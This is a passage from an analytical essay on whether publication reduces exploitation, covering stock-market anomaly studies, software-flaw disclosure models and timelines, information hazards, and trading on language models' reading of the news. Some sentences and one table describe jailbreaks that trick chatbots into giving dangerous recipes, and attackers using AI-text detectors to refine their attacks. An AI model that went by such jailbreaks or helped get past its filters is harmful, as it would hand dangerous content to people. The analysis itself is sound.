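Jacobs and Müller compared countries instead. They calculated 241 anomalies in 39 stock markets from 1980 to 2015 and split each anomaly's record at the end of the original sample and at publication, as McLean and Pontiff had. The table gives average monthly returns in basis points, with ranges covering different groups of foreign markets and different ways of combining them.

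| | United States | Other markets |
|---|---|---|
| In-sample | 74 | 37 to 48 |
| Between sample and publication | 47 | 44 to 60 |
| After publication | 29 | 42 to 56 |

The United States was the only country where anomaly returns reliably fell after publication. Traders could have caused the fall, but so could luck. Economists discovered most of these anomalies in US data, so luck would have inflated the original US returns but not those in other countries.

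The levels of the returns are more informative than the changes in them. Nobody had picked these patterns for how well they worked in Germany or Australia, yet after the original samples they earned about two thirds as much in major foreign markets as they had originally earned in the United States. Jacobs and Müller treat the one-third shortfall as a rough upper limit on how much of the original US return was luck. The limit depends on the measure. Falck and colleagues, using Sharpe ratios and adjusting for the smaller number of shares in foreign markets, found that eight of them delivered 41 per cent of the US in-sample figure by one method and 73 per cent by another.

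Before publication, the US return had fallen to 47 basis points, about what the same patterns earned abroad. A lucky start in the United States could explain that fall, but not the drop after publication to 29 basis points, well below the foreign level. In Jacobs and Müller's regression, the drop after publication was about 17 basis points, or 24 per cent of the in-sample return, and one that large would arise by chance only about 3 times in 100.

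The US fall after publication remained significant when Jacobs and Müller repeated McLean and Pontiff's same-month comparison. A general fall in US trading costs, another possible explanation for the second step, would produce that result only if it helped traders more with published anomalies than with unpublished ones.

The foreign results also show that publication alone is not enough to lower returns. Fund managers in London and Tokyo can read the same journals, but returns there did not reliably fall after publication. Jacobs and Müller suggest that barriers to investing across borders keep investors from trading on the anomalies. When they looked only at large companies, or at anomalies that had been about as profitable abroad as in the United States, they sometimes found a fall in the major foreign markets too, though it was usually smaller than the American one.

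### Cheaper trading

In 2001, US exchanges switched from quoting share prices in fractions of a dollar to quoting them in cents (*decimalisation*), which let the gap between buying and selling prices shrink. Chordia, Subrahmanyam and Tong (2014), in *Have Capital Market Anomalies Attenuated in the Recent Era of High Liquidity*, found that the average return from trading on prominent anomalies roughly halved afterwards, and linked the decline to growth in hedge funds, short selling and trading volume. Auer and Rottmann later extended that study to other countries and found no robust fall in the United States or in most other markets, according to Quantpedia's *Does High Market Liquidity Cause Vanishing Equity Anomaly Returns?*

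Brogaard and colleagues tried to divide the blame directly. They used 204 anomalies and estimated

return(j,t) = α + β₁ · P(j,t) + β₂ · D(t) + β₃ · L(j,t) + year effects + error,

where P is 1 once anomaly j is published, D is 1 after April 2001 and L measures how heavily investors traded the shares concerned. Their main version leaves out L. Publication lowered the return by 0.14 percentage points a month and decimalisation lowered it by 0.80. They compared both with the fall in the average return from 1.6 per cent a month in 2000 to 0.3 per cent two decades later, a drop of 1.3 points. On that basis, publication explains 11 per cent of the decline, decimalisation 61 per cent and general changes in the market the other 28.

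These shares are much less reliable than they look. The year effects give each calendar year its own average, and decimalisation happened on the same date for all anomalies. D is therefore constant in every year except 2001, and the year effect absorbs it. The 0.80 estimate comes from comparing the first months of 2001 with the rest of that year, during the collapse in internet stocks. A few unusual months could easily produce an estimate that large.

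The loss is 11 per cent when measured from the year 2000, which was an extraordinary peak. The average in-sample return in the same study was only about 0.60 per cent a month, and a loss of 0.14 points is 23 per cent of that. But Brogaard and colleagues compare published months with all earlier months, including those of the original sample, so some of the 23 per cent may be luck.

Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, separate the effect of the time period from that of company size. They calculate the median return of about 200 published anomalies, in basis points a month, before trading costs. The right-hand column includes only the larger companies that together make up 90 per cent of the market's value.

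| | All shares | Larger companies only |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2005 | 48 | 26 |
| From 2006 | 19 | 7 |

About half of the early return depended on the smallest companies, which big funds can hardly trade. After 2005 the median return fell by 60 per cent across all shares and by 73 per cent among larger companies. This is consistent with arbitrage, which should reduce returns by a larger proportion where trading is cheapest. Perhaps little of the remaining 7 basis points is real. If all true returns were zero, the anomalies' t-statistics would still have a variance of about 1, and among larger companies after 2005 the variance was 1.09. When Chen and Welch adjusted for luck on that basis, their estimate of the best anomaly's return fell from 66 basis points a month to 6.

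This is a good guide to what an investor can still earn, but it doesn't isolate the effect of publication. Chen and Welch include anomalies in the later period whether or not they had been published by then, and they attribute the decline to publication and better trading technology together.

*The Race to Exploit Anomalies and the Cost of Slow Trading* (Kaplanski, 2021) gives some evidence that traders do respond to discoveries. Across 71 anomalies, the first day's return contributed 3 per cent of the portfolio's value before the discovery and 12 per cent afterwards, which suggests that investors had begun competing to enter the trade early. But markets as a whole also became faster over these decades, so discovery may not explain all of the change.

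The fall in returns may also require both publication and lower trading costs. Suppose an anomaly earns 60 basis points, trading on it costs 50, and investors will not bother for the remaining 10. Publishing a paper about it then has no effect on the return. If the cost later drops to 20, investors who have read the paper start trading and drive the return down to 20. Removing either the paper or the cost reduction would have prevented the whole 40-point fall, so the fall cannot be split into a percentage due to each. In such a case, researchers can only measure how much difference publication made at a given level of trading costs, which is why comparisons between anomalies in the same month are the most useful here.

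### How much of the 58 per cent belongs to publication

The 58 per cent fall shrinks to 53 per cent when McLean and Pontiff compare anomalies within the same month. Subtracting 12 points for luck leaves about 41, a reasonable ceiling for the effect of spreading the finding, including to people who learned of it from a talk or a draft. The true effect is probably smaller, since luck may account for more than 12 points and some traders would have found the pattern themselves.

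The drop specifically after journal publication is smaller, at about 23 per cent of the original return in McLean and Pontiff's same-month comparison and 24 per cent in Jacobs and Müller's US data. Brogaard and colleagues' estimate also works out at 23 per cent, though that figure includes some luck. All three studies use many of the same anomalies and the same decades of US share prices, so their agreement provides less support than agreement between independent estimates would.

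Returns on Chen and colleagues' unpublished patterns fell as much as returns on the published ones, and neither luck nor spillover from the papers explains this well. This moves the estimate of the loss caused by publication towards zero. The strongest evidence that publication does cause some loss is that US returns fell below foreign ones after publication, and that the US fall remained after Jacobs and Müller allowed for changes common to all anomalies in a month.

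Publication itself probably caused between 10 and 25 of the 58 percentage points. It could have caused none of them, or it could have caused around 40 if early readers did much of the trading before the journal appeared.

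## When exploitation uses up the opportunity and when it does not

When traders profit from a mispricing, their trades shrink it. Suppose a share is worth $100 but sells for $98. The first buyers can gain $2 a share, but their orders push the price up, and someone who buys at $99.50 can gain only 50 cents. This is *rival exploitation*, in which one user's gain leaves less for the next.

Breaking into a computer, unlike trading on an anomaly, doesn't use up the opportunity. A request that lets one intruder into an unpatched React server will let in another an hour later, and it keeps working until the server's owner installs the patch. The fall in returns on published anomalies therefore doesn't by itself show that people will exploit a software flaw or an AI capability less after publication.

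### Where the analogy breaks

The argument from the stock market to other discoveries has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Publication spreads knowledge of an opportunity to more people who can use it.
2. Those people compete, so each one's gain leaves less for the others.
3. Using the opportunity removes it.
4. Therefore publication makes exploitation fall.

The three premises roughly hold for market anomalies, and returns fall after publication even though trading volume rises. In other fields, publication may still spread knowledge, but the other two premises often fail.

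| | Do users compete? | Does use remove the opportunity? | What ends it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock-market anomaly | Yes | Yes, until trading costs exceed the profit | Trading |
| Software flaw | Sometimes | No | The maker writes a patch and owners install it |
| Jailbreak | Rarely | No | The developer retrains the model or adds a filter |
| General AI capability | It depends on the use | No | Usually nothing |

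Attackers can compete over a software flaw without closing it. The coin miners on the Japanese server probably reduced one another's income, but this did not make the server safer. People who use a jailbreak usually don't even compete. Someone who tricks a chatbot into giving a dangerous recipe leaves the recipe just as available to the next person. A general capability, such as translating a contract, is not a fault, and most people would not want it removed.

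Heavy use can still end an opportunity indirectly, because defenders notice it. Thousands of people pasting the same jailbreak into a chatbot are easier to spot than one. But someone then has to fix the flaw, whereas in a market the trades themselves remove the mispricing.

According to the outline in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Peter Swire compared exploiting flaws with the efficient capital markets hypothesis in a 2004 article, while discussing when attackers already know of a flaw. The hypothesis holds that prices already reflect the available information. If many skilled people are searching the same software, a public warning may tell them little, just as a newspaper tip is worth little once traders have acted on the news. This is a reason to doubt that publication spreads much new knowledge, but it gives no reason to think that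 attackers close the flaws they find.

Attackers may even get better with practice. Swire points out that a hidden defence works best against a first attack, and that hackers can easily probe firewalls and mass-market software again and again. The security blog Shostack + Friends (2004) adds, in a post on Swire's article, that it is hard to estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt, and that defenders who underestimate this make bad decisions.

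### Counting attacker-days

A simple model shows what is at stake when use does not close the opening:

total exploitation = number of exploiters × time the opening lasts.

The figures in this table are invented.

| | Groups using the flaw | Days it stays open | Attacker-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody publishes | 1 | 300 | 300 |
| Someone publishes, slow repair | 100 | 90 | 9,000 |
| Someone publishes, fast repair | 100 | 3 | 300 |

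In the second row, publication shortens the life of the flaw by 70 per cent, but total exploitation is 30 times as high because 100 times as many groups exploit it. Publication would avoid increasing total exploitation only if the flaw were closed within 3 days.

Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, called the same quantity a "window of exposure". In *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier (2000) plots the risk from a flaw over time and aims to minimise the area under the curve. The risk is low while only a few people know of the flaw. It rises when someone announces the flaw and climbs much faster when someone releases an automatic attack tool. It falls as owners install the patch, though some never do.

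Owners don't all patch on the same day, so a more realistic total weights each attacker-day by the share of servers still vulnerable. If 100 groups are attacking and owners patch half of the remaining servers every 10 days, the total is 100 × 10/ln 2, or about 1,440 attacker-days. To reduce it to 300, owners would have to patch half of the remaining servers about every two days.

In the model, an embargo can also help. Suppose the finder tells only the software's maker, who takes 60 days to write a patch. Meanwhile, the one group that already knows of the flaw uses it for 60 attacker-days. Publishing with the patch then at least breaks even if 100 groups have no more than 2.4 days to use the flaw. That is slightly tighter than the 3-day limit, but the patch is available from the first day. If the finder had published at once, the 100 groups would also have had the 60 days it took to write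 the patch.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that one group already has the flaw. If nobody has it and nobody would ever find it, silence leads to no attacks and publication can only add them. If ten groups have it, publication has 30 days to prevent as many attacks as it adds. How often other people find the same flaw therefore matters as much as how quickly it is repaired.

No real finder faces a choice as clear as the one between 300 attacker-days and 9,000. Schneier doubts that anyone controls either side of the calculation. Someone else may publish a flaw that its finder has kept quiet, and even after publication the maker may not write a patch or the owners may not install it. In early 2000, thieves stole credit card details through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, although a patch had existed for a year and a half.

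### Cases the model gets wrong

Some flaws have no practical repair. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which meant replacing locks by hand all over the world. In such cases publication adds attackers and barely shortens the time they have. It may still help a few owners who can afford new locks, or who would otherwise trust the old ones with something valuable.

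The model errs in the opposite direction when a target is worth attacking only once. Suppose a flaw affects 10,000 servers, each holding a customer list that loses its value once somebody has stolen it. One group can break into 40 servers a day, so if the flaw stays secret for 300 days, the group has time to rob all 10,000. After publication, 100 such groups could rob them all in two and a half days, but they can't rob more than 10,000. Publication therefore reduces the total harm by every server patched before the thieves arrive, even though attacker-days may rise. With these invented figures, counting attacker-days would lead a finder to the wrong decision.

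Attackers also differ in how much damage they do in a day. An intelligence agency that reads a government's mail for 300 days may do more harm than 100 groups of cryptocurrency miners. Publication would probably end the spying, because the government would patch its servers, and the new attackers would be mostly petty criminals. Counting all attackers equally therefore makes publication look worse than it is in this case, but would understate its harm if the new attackers were more dangerous than those who already knew about the flaw.

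Finally, the model treats each flaw in isolation, so it leaves out effects on how other flaws are patched. Advocates of full disclosure want to embarrass makers into patching faster next time, and that benefit does not appear in the count for the published flaw. A company may also have dozens of patches waiting, and rushing one can delay the rest.

### What decides the number of attackers and the speed of repair

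*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the conditions that make a publication more useful to attackers or to defenders. In the model's terms, the conditions about attackers determine how many exploiters publication adds, and the conditions about defenders determine how much sooner publication closes the opening.

| Factor | Publication is more dangerous when |
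|---|---|
| Attackers' other sources | Attackers could not have found the knowledge themselves or learned it from one another |
| Attackers' ability to use it | They read and understand research, and the publication contains everything they need |
| Transferability | A description of a defence also shows how to get round it |
| Defenders' other sources | Defenders already know of the problem, so the warning adds nothing |
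| Defenders' ability to use it | Few defenders can turn the knowledge into protection |
| Effort on solutions | Publication brings in few new people to work on one |
| Available solutions | The weakness is basic to how the system works, or the attack is too powerful to stop |
| Cost of spreading a solution | Many people must each change something, rather than one company changing its website |

Whichever side publication favours, its effect grows with the size of the possible harm. Publishing a flaw in Facebook matters more than publishing the same flaw in a small website.

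Publication makes the most difference to attackers of moderate ability, whom Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone". The least able can't apply the knowledge, and the most able could have discovered it themselves. Who is in this zone depends on what researchers release. Ready-made code helps people with little skill, while the trained parameters of an AI model help people who could not afford to train one. A new scientific insight helps groups that are almost capable enough to have reached it themselves. Researchers therefore have options between publishing everything and keeping silent, such as describing a result but withholding the code.

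Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and news. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics also drew comparisons with computer security. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, released his own team's model at once and argued that researchers needed such tools to guard against malicious uses, as security researchers do. Two students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published it. One of them criticised OpenAI's delay of several months, noting that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before disclosing them.

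Shevlane and Dafoe warn against borrowing these norms for AI. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software update can change.

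Software that detects AI-generated speech or text is a weaker defense than a patch. To catch a faked voice, a company would have to monitor its telephone calls, and the software would sometimes flag real voices. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their attacks. In tests of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, its detector had more trouble catching articles that had already passed it, unless it was retrained on many of them. If the defender is a large technology company, it may also be the party most likely to have already made the discovery, in which case publication helps it little.

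Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude from this that publishing AI research worsens security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They set aside the general benefits of open science, which could outweigh the loss. The contrast with software flaws is weaker for a model available only through its developer's servers, because the developer can change it for everyone at once, which is closer to fixing a website than to changing how people use the telephone.

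The most doubtful step in the framework is its treatment of other researchers who are about to publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ignore them and to ask which decision they would want the whole field to take. But if a laboratory withholds a result and a rival publishes it a month later, the laboratory has delayed both attackers and defenders by a month and lost its chance to present the result in the way most useful to defenders. The advice makes sense for a conference or a funder that can set a rule for many laboratories, since otherwise each could excuse itself by pointing to the others. A single laboratory that wants to predict the effects of its own paper has to take the rival into account.

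### Information hazards

Publication can increase exploitation even when it contains no usable method. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined a broader term, "information hazard", that covers such cases. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it.

The hazard takes several forms. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus is a *data hazard*, because the details are dangerous. The idea of building a bomb by splitting atoms was an *idea hazard*, because capable physicists could work out the details. Just showing that something is possible can encourage others to attempt it. Even without technical details, readers of the React advisory learned that there was a flaw to look for.

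Drawing attention to information that is already public can create an *attention hazard*. Someone who wants to do harm has many possible methods and must search for a good one. A committee of experts that publishes a list of a country's worst weaknesses does much of that search for him, even if every item was already in a library. So "it was already known" is a poor defence of a publication that makes an obscure method famous.

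Trying to hide something can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. A laboratory that announces it has found something too dangerous to publish runs a similar risk.

The concept's main weakness is that it covers too much. Nearly any useful truth could help somebody do harm, so calling a finding an information hazard does not settle whether to publish it. Bostrom says that he lists harms without weighing them against benefits. Secrecy has drawbacks too, and the people who decide on it may gain from it. Bostrom cites the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets gives insiders status and power, which inclines them to see publication as a threat. Kantrowitz thought that openness would make a country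 stronger, even militarily. Outsiders can't easily check a claim of danger, since the evidence for it is part of the secret.

This objection is strongest against indefinite secrecy controlled by people who benefit from it. It is much weaker against an embargo of 60 or 90 days, after which everyone can examine the flaw and judge whether the delay was reasonable.

### Trading on a language model's reading of the news

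Reading comprehension is a general capability, and one person's use of it doesn't reduce anyone else's. Trading on what one has read is rival, meaning that the profit one trader takes is no longer available to others. If this distinction is right, a language model that reads financial news well should stay as good at reading while the profit from trading on its interpretations shrinks.

In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023, revised October 2025), Lopez-Lira and Tang tested such a trade. They gave GPT-4 headlines about 4,123 US companies from October 2021 to May 2024, after the model's training data ended, and asked whether each was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term. One headline reported that the insurer Cigna had dropped its pursuit of its rival Humana and planned to buy back its own shares. A commercial scoring system rated this as good news for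 Humana, but GPT-4 rated it as bad because Humana's shareholders might lose the premium that a buyer would have paid.

Most of the price change came before anyone could trade on the headline. But prices kept drifting in the direction GPT-4 had indicated for up to two days, especially for small companies and after bad news. For news released while the market was closed, Lopez-Lira and Tang simulated buying the shares with good headlines at the next opening, shorting those with bad ones, and closing both positions at the end of the day. This earned an average of 0.34 per cent a day before trading costs, but lost money if each round trip cost 0.2 per cent.

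Its Sharpe ratio fell throughout the period.

| Period | Annualised Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| October to December 2021 | 6.54 |
| 2022 | 3.68 |
| 2023 | 2.33 |
| January to May 2024 | 1.22 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang explain the fall with a model in which the share price is an average of traders' estimates, weighted by their precision. Some traders read the news quickly and well, while others take in only part of it at first. When the slower traders start to use a good language model, their estimates improve and the price immediately moves closer to the right value, leaving less drift to profit from. One would expect rival exploitation to cause this fall even if GPT-4 read the news as well as before.

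The dates fit this explanation less well. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and Lopez-Lira and Tang first circulated their paper on 6 April 2023. *Fortune* reported the finding two weeks later in *The researchers that discovered ChatGPT can predict stock price movements* (Brewster, 2023). But more than half of the total fall had occurred by 2022, when the paper did not exist and ChatGPT was available for only about a month. The paper's publication therefore can't explain the early fall. Investment firms' use of generative AI may explain part of it, since some were already adopting the technology that year and an earlier model, GPT-3.5, had been available since March.

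The yearly figures are also noisy. A Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 2 when measured over one quarter and about 1.5 when measured over five months. The whole fall, from 6.54 to 1.22, is only about twice its standard error, and the part after the paper appeared could easily be due to chance. Lopez-Lira and Tang call the evidence suggestive and accept that changing market conditions may have contributed. Lopez-Lira later said in i3 Invest's *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage* that the basic strategy had probably already stopped working.

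ChatGPT outages are a cleaner test of whether investors use the tool at all, because their causes are unrelated to the news. SUFE's *Generative AI and the stock market* describes how Cheng Qiang, Lin Pengkai and Zhao Yue tracked US trading during such outages. This method can show whether investors depend on the tool in the short run, but not whether two years of growing use made a particular strategy less profitable.

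More recent tests found little profit left. Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, had language-model trading agents make decisions before 598 earnings announcements and after 409 price falls on bad news. Before the announcements, the agents mostly bought, and they earned about as much as an investor who bought every time. After the falls, none of the agents' selections did better than buying every share that had fallen. However, Wang studied large US companies, and Lopez-Lira and Tang had found that the prices of large companies did not drift after bad news even in their earlier period. The profit may have disappeared, or there may never have been much in these shares.

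Wang also found an apparent edge that could shrink without any traders exploiting it. Given only a company's ticker symbol and the dates, one model correctly predicted the direction of 59.2 per cent of the announcements from before its training data ended, but 53.3 per cent of later ones. It had probably memorised some of the earlier outcomes, which would inflate its accuracy much as luck inflates an anomaly's in-sample return. A researcher who tested the model across both periods could mistake the drop for the effect of competition. Lopez-Lira and Tang avoided this problem by starting their test after GPT-4's training data ended.

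*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) supports their account of how use corrects prices. It simulates a market in a single asset, where language models trade alongside participants who buy and sell at random. As models replaced the random traders, the price followed the asset's true value more closely with all three models tested. This is an easy comparison, though, because almost any trader who responds to a gap between price and value will bring the price closer to value than random trading would. In real markets, language models partly replace human analysts rather than random traders.

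Trading can also make a price less accurate if many traders share a mistake. *AI Trading* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of thousands of trading systems that rely on one model, GPT-4, when it misreads a certain type of earnings report. Their orders would push the price away from the company's value, and that move could trigger more orders in the same direction. Exploitation would then increase the mispricing, and the profit would go to whoever read the report correctly and traded against these systems.

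## What disclosure does to attacks on software

In the attacker-day model, the effect of publishing a software flaw depends on how many groups start to exploit it and how quickly owners install the patch. Much of the disagreement about disclosure comes from different guesses about these two quantities. Researchers have now measured both, although some of the best-known figures seem to contradict each other.

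### Three ways to handle a flaw

Supporters of full disclosure would publish a flaw even before a patch exists. They argue that criminals or spies may already know about it, in which case secrecy protects only the maker's reputation. Customers who know about the flaw can switch off the affected feature or watch for intruders, and a maker with angry customers will write a patch sooner.

Supporters of coordinated disclosure agree that makers need pressure, but they don't want attackers to have the details before customers have a patch. Most customers can do little without one. A deadline keeps pressure on the maker while allowing time to finish the repair. In *SoK*, a survey of how AI is changing the search for flaws, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) point out that this practice assumes nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime.

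In *quiet fixing*, the maker puts the repair into an ordinary update without mentioning the flaw. The argument for it is that an announcement mainly helps attackers, by telling them what to try on customers who haven't updated. This is most convincing for online services, where the company repairs its own servers and customers have nothing to install. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that cloud providers often fix AI-found flaws this way, without requesting an entry in the public list. The argument is weaker for software that customers update themselves, because they can't tell that the update is urgent, while attackers can still find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new.

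The best choice can therefore depend on the flaw. Full disclosure makes most sense when attackers are already using the flaw and customers can protect themselves without a patch. Fixing the flaw quietly makes most sense when the maker can repair every copy itself.

### A 90-day deadline, step by step

Suppose a researcher reports a flaw on 1 March with a 90-day deadline.

1. The researcher sends the maker a private report, usually with an input that triggers the flaw, and names 30 May as the day the details will become public.
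2. The maker's staff check that the flaw is real and decide how serious it is.
3. Programmers write a patch and test whether it removes the cause without breaking anything else.
4. The maker releases the patch on, say, 10 May. A *CVE record*, which is a numbered entry in the public list of known flaws, appears at about the same time.
5. Owners install the patch. The deadline doesn't bind them, and some take months.
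6. If the maker still has no patch on 30 May, the researcher publishes the details anyway.

The deadline works only if software makers believe that the researcher will publish the flaw when it expires. Researchers do not always do so. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) notes that more than 150 of the AI-found flaws in Anthropic's disclosure ledger had passed the company's own deadline without any new disclosure.

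The Zero Day Initiative, which pays researchers for flaws and reports them to the makers, sets a longer deadline of 120 days. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Medians so close to the limit suggest that makers work to the deadline and would patch sooner if it were shorter. Only a comparison with makers who faced no deadline could confirm this, and the sample leaves out flaws that makers never fixed. In the most recent quarter, which includes only 28 fixed cases, the median rose to 148 days.

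Some software makers need much less time. Google's Chrome team fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 50 days between 2020 and 2023, and in 36 to 45 days in 2026.

### Attacks before and after disclosure

In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013), a study first presented in 2012, Bilge and Dumitras measured how attackers used software flaws before anyone disclosed them. Such attacks are hard to measure because nobody is looking for an attack on an unknown flaw, so the researchers searched old records. Customers of the security company Symantec who agreed to share data had been sending it details of every program file they downloaded, harmful or not. These records began in February 2008 and grew to cover about 300 million files on 11 million computers.

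Bilge and Dumitras took known flaws in Windows and Windows programs from public databases and looked up which viruses and worms exploited each one. They collected the digital fingerprints of the files that Symantec's antivirus software had identified as those viruses and worms, then searched the download records for them. If a file had appeared on somebody's computer before the flaw it exploited was disclosed, attackers had used that flaw as a zero-day.

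They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which were not previously known to have been zero-days. The attacks had gone on for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, and for 312 days on average. Fifteen of the 18 flaws were used to attack fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. The worm Conficker was an exception, infecting about 370,000 machines over more than two months before anyone detected it.

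After disclosure, the number of different malicious files exploiting these flaws rose by between 183 and 85,000 a day. Bilge and Dumitras describe this as an increase in attacks of up to roughly 100,000-fold. They also studied other flaws disclosed between 2008 and 2011. Of those that attackers went on to exploit, 42 per cent came under attack within 30 days of disclosure.

The number of files is a poor measure of the number of attacks, though. Criminals often repackage the same exploit as a new file so that antivirus software won't recognise it, and they have more reason to do this once the software can detect the exploit. Bilge and Dumitras doubt that repackaging alone could explain such a large rise, and think that other criminals copied exploits that had already worked. That is plausible, but the number of victims may have risen by much less than the 100,000-fold increase in files.

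The search method also exaggerates the contrast between attacks before and after disclosure. It could find an early attack only if Symantec later identified the same file, so it would miss a spy who used a custom-made file against one ministry and then discarded it. The true number of attacks before disclosure was therefore probably higher. The data also exclude flaws that nobody ever disclosed. The 312-day figure is a low estimate too, because some attacks had probably started before the records did.

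A larger problem is that growing attacks can lead to disclosure. An attacker who moves from ten targets to ten thousand is far more likely to be noticed, and the flaw then becomes public while the attacks are still spreading. Some of the rise might therefore have happened without disclosure. The study has no comparison group of flaws that stayed secret, and it doesn't distinguish flaws disclosed with a patch from those disclosed without one. It is good evidence that small secret attacks often precede much wider ones, but it can't show whether full disclosure, coordinated disclosure or quiet fixing would have led to less harm.

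### More published flaws, but few more early attacks

Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 published software flaws (CVE records) from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The number grew at least partly because AI systems had become good at finding flaws. If attackers had exploited the same share of published flaws as before, the number exploited should also have more than doubled.

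VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation, learned of 495 flaws that attackers had begun to exploit in the first half of the year. That was 10 per cent more than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose by 45 per cent. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication. The corresponding figures were 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025.

So the number of early attacks seems to depend on more than the number of announcements. Attackers may already have had more flaws than they had time to use. Many of the new flaws may also have been in obscure software, or evidence of attacks may emerge later, as VulnCheck warns it often does.

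Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation. According to Markovic, the group recorded 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, or about 18 a month, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about 11 a month. All of the increase in the monthly rate was in flaws that Google rates as high-risk, which rose from 28 in 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026. Other flaws stayed at about eight a month.

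This may explain part of the difference from VulnCheck. A third of the 495 flaws VulnCheck counted were in content management systems, the software behind many ordinary websites, and many of those were in small add-ons for WordPress. Attackers could be exploiting more of the serious flaws that Google tracks while the total number of early attacks stays the same.

Google thinks that most of the growth came from flaws that already had a patch. Greig (2026), in *Google*, quotes Google's researchers as saying that attackers may be using AI tools to analyse patches, announcements and published exploits, because this is easier than discovering new flaws. If so, publication now helps attackers more than it used to. But the number of zero-days also rose, from 8 a month to 11.

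### Whether attackers prefer the flaws that AI finds

VulnCheck also checked 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI and had evidence of attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent. The share for all flaws in the first half of 2026 was 1.4 per cent, so VulnCheck saw no sign that AI-found flaws are more likely to be exploited.

With only 14 cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.2 per cent. The comparison with 1.4 per cent is also uneven, because VulnCheck divided all 495 newly exploited flaws, some of them many years old, by the number of flaws published in the half-year. Counting only the 200 or so that attackers exploited within a month of publication gives about 0.6 per cent. AI-found flaws are nearly all recent, so the fair comparison is with other recent flaws over the same length of time. That comparison might show that attackers exploit AI-found flaws more often.

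Such a preference would make sense. Markovic reports that half of the flaws Google thinks AI discovered let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26 per cent of other flaws. Google's researchers attribute this largely to people directing the AI systems at important software. However, nobody labels AI-found flaws consistently, so both Google and VulnCheck are working with incomplete lists.

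### Why the times to exploit disagree

Mandiant, a part of Google that investigates break-ins, publishes the most alarming figures on speed. Duo's *Time-to-Exploit* puts the mean time to exploit at 63 days for 2018 and 2019 and 44 days for 2020 and early 2021. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that it fell to 32 days for 2021 and 2022 and to 5 days for 2023, and its *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives minus 1 day for 2024. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates minus 7 days for 2025, which means the average attack began a week before the patch came out.

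The other two series look quite different, largely because they measure different things.

| | Flaws included | Start of the count | End of the count | Type of average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Exploited flaws in its yearly analysis | Release of the patch | First known attack | Mean | −7 days in 2025 |
| VulnCheck | All flaws newly known to be exploited, whatever their age | Publication of the CVE record | Earliest evidence of an attack | Median | 120 days in 2025, 80 in early 2026 |
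| Lbath and colleagues | Flaws that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of the CVE record | Publication of the CVE record | CISA's listing | Median | 2 to 5 days every year since 2022 |

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose attackers first exploited ten flaws on these days, counted from the release of each patch: −100, −30, −10, 2, 4, 6, 10, 20, 35 and 300.

| Calculation | Time to exploit |
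|---|---|
| Mean, leaving out the slowest attack | −7 days |
| Mean of all ten | 24 days |
| Median of all ten | 5 days |
| Median of the seven first attacked after the patch | 10 days |

Leaving out slow attacks lowered Mandiant's mean time to exploit for 2023 from 47 days to 5, according to prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*, an unsigned summary of Mandiant's analysis. The lower figure excludes 15 flaws that attackers took unusually long to exploit.

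The results also depend on the starting date. If the makers in the example published details two weeks after each patch and we counted from publication instead of the patch, the median for all ten flaws would fall from 5 days to −9. The share of flaws attacked before the count began would rise from three in ten to seven in ten, even though the attacks happened on the same days.

The mix of flaws can also move a mean. If z is the share of zero-days, m₀ their average time to exploit and m₁ the average for all other flaws, then

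mean time to exploit = z · m₀ + (1 − z) · m₁.

Suppose attackers exploit zero-days an average of 30 days before the patch and other flaws an average of 40 days after it. If half the flaws are zero-days, the average time from patch to exploitation is 5 days. If 70 per cent are, the average is −9 days, even though attackers exploit neither kind any faster.

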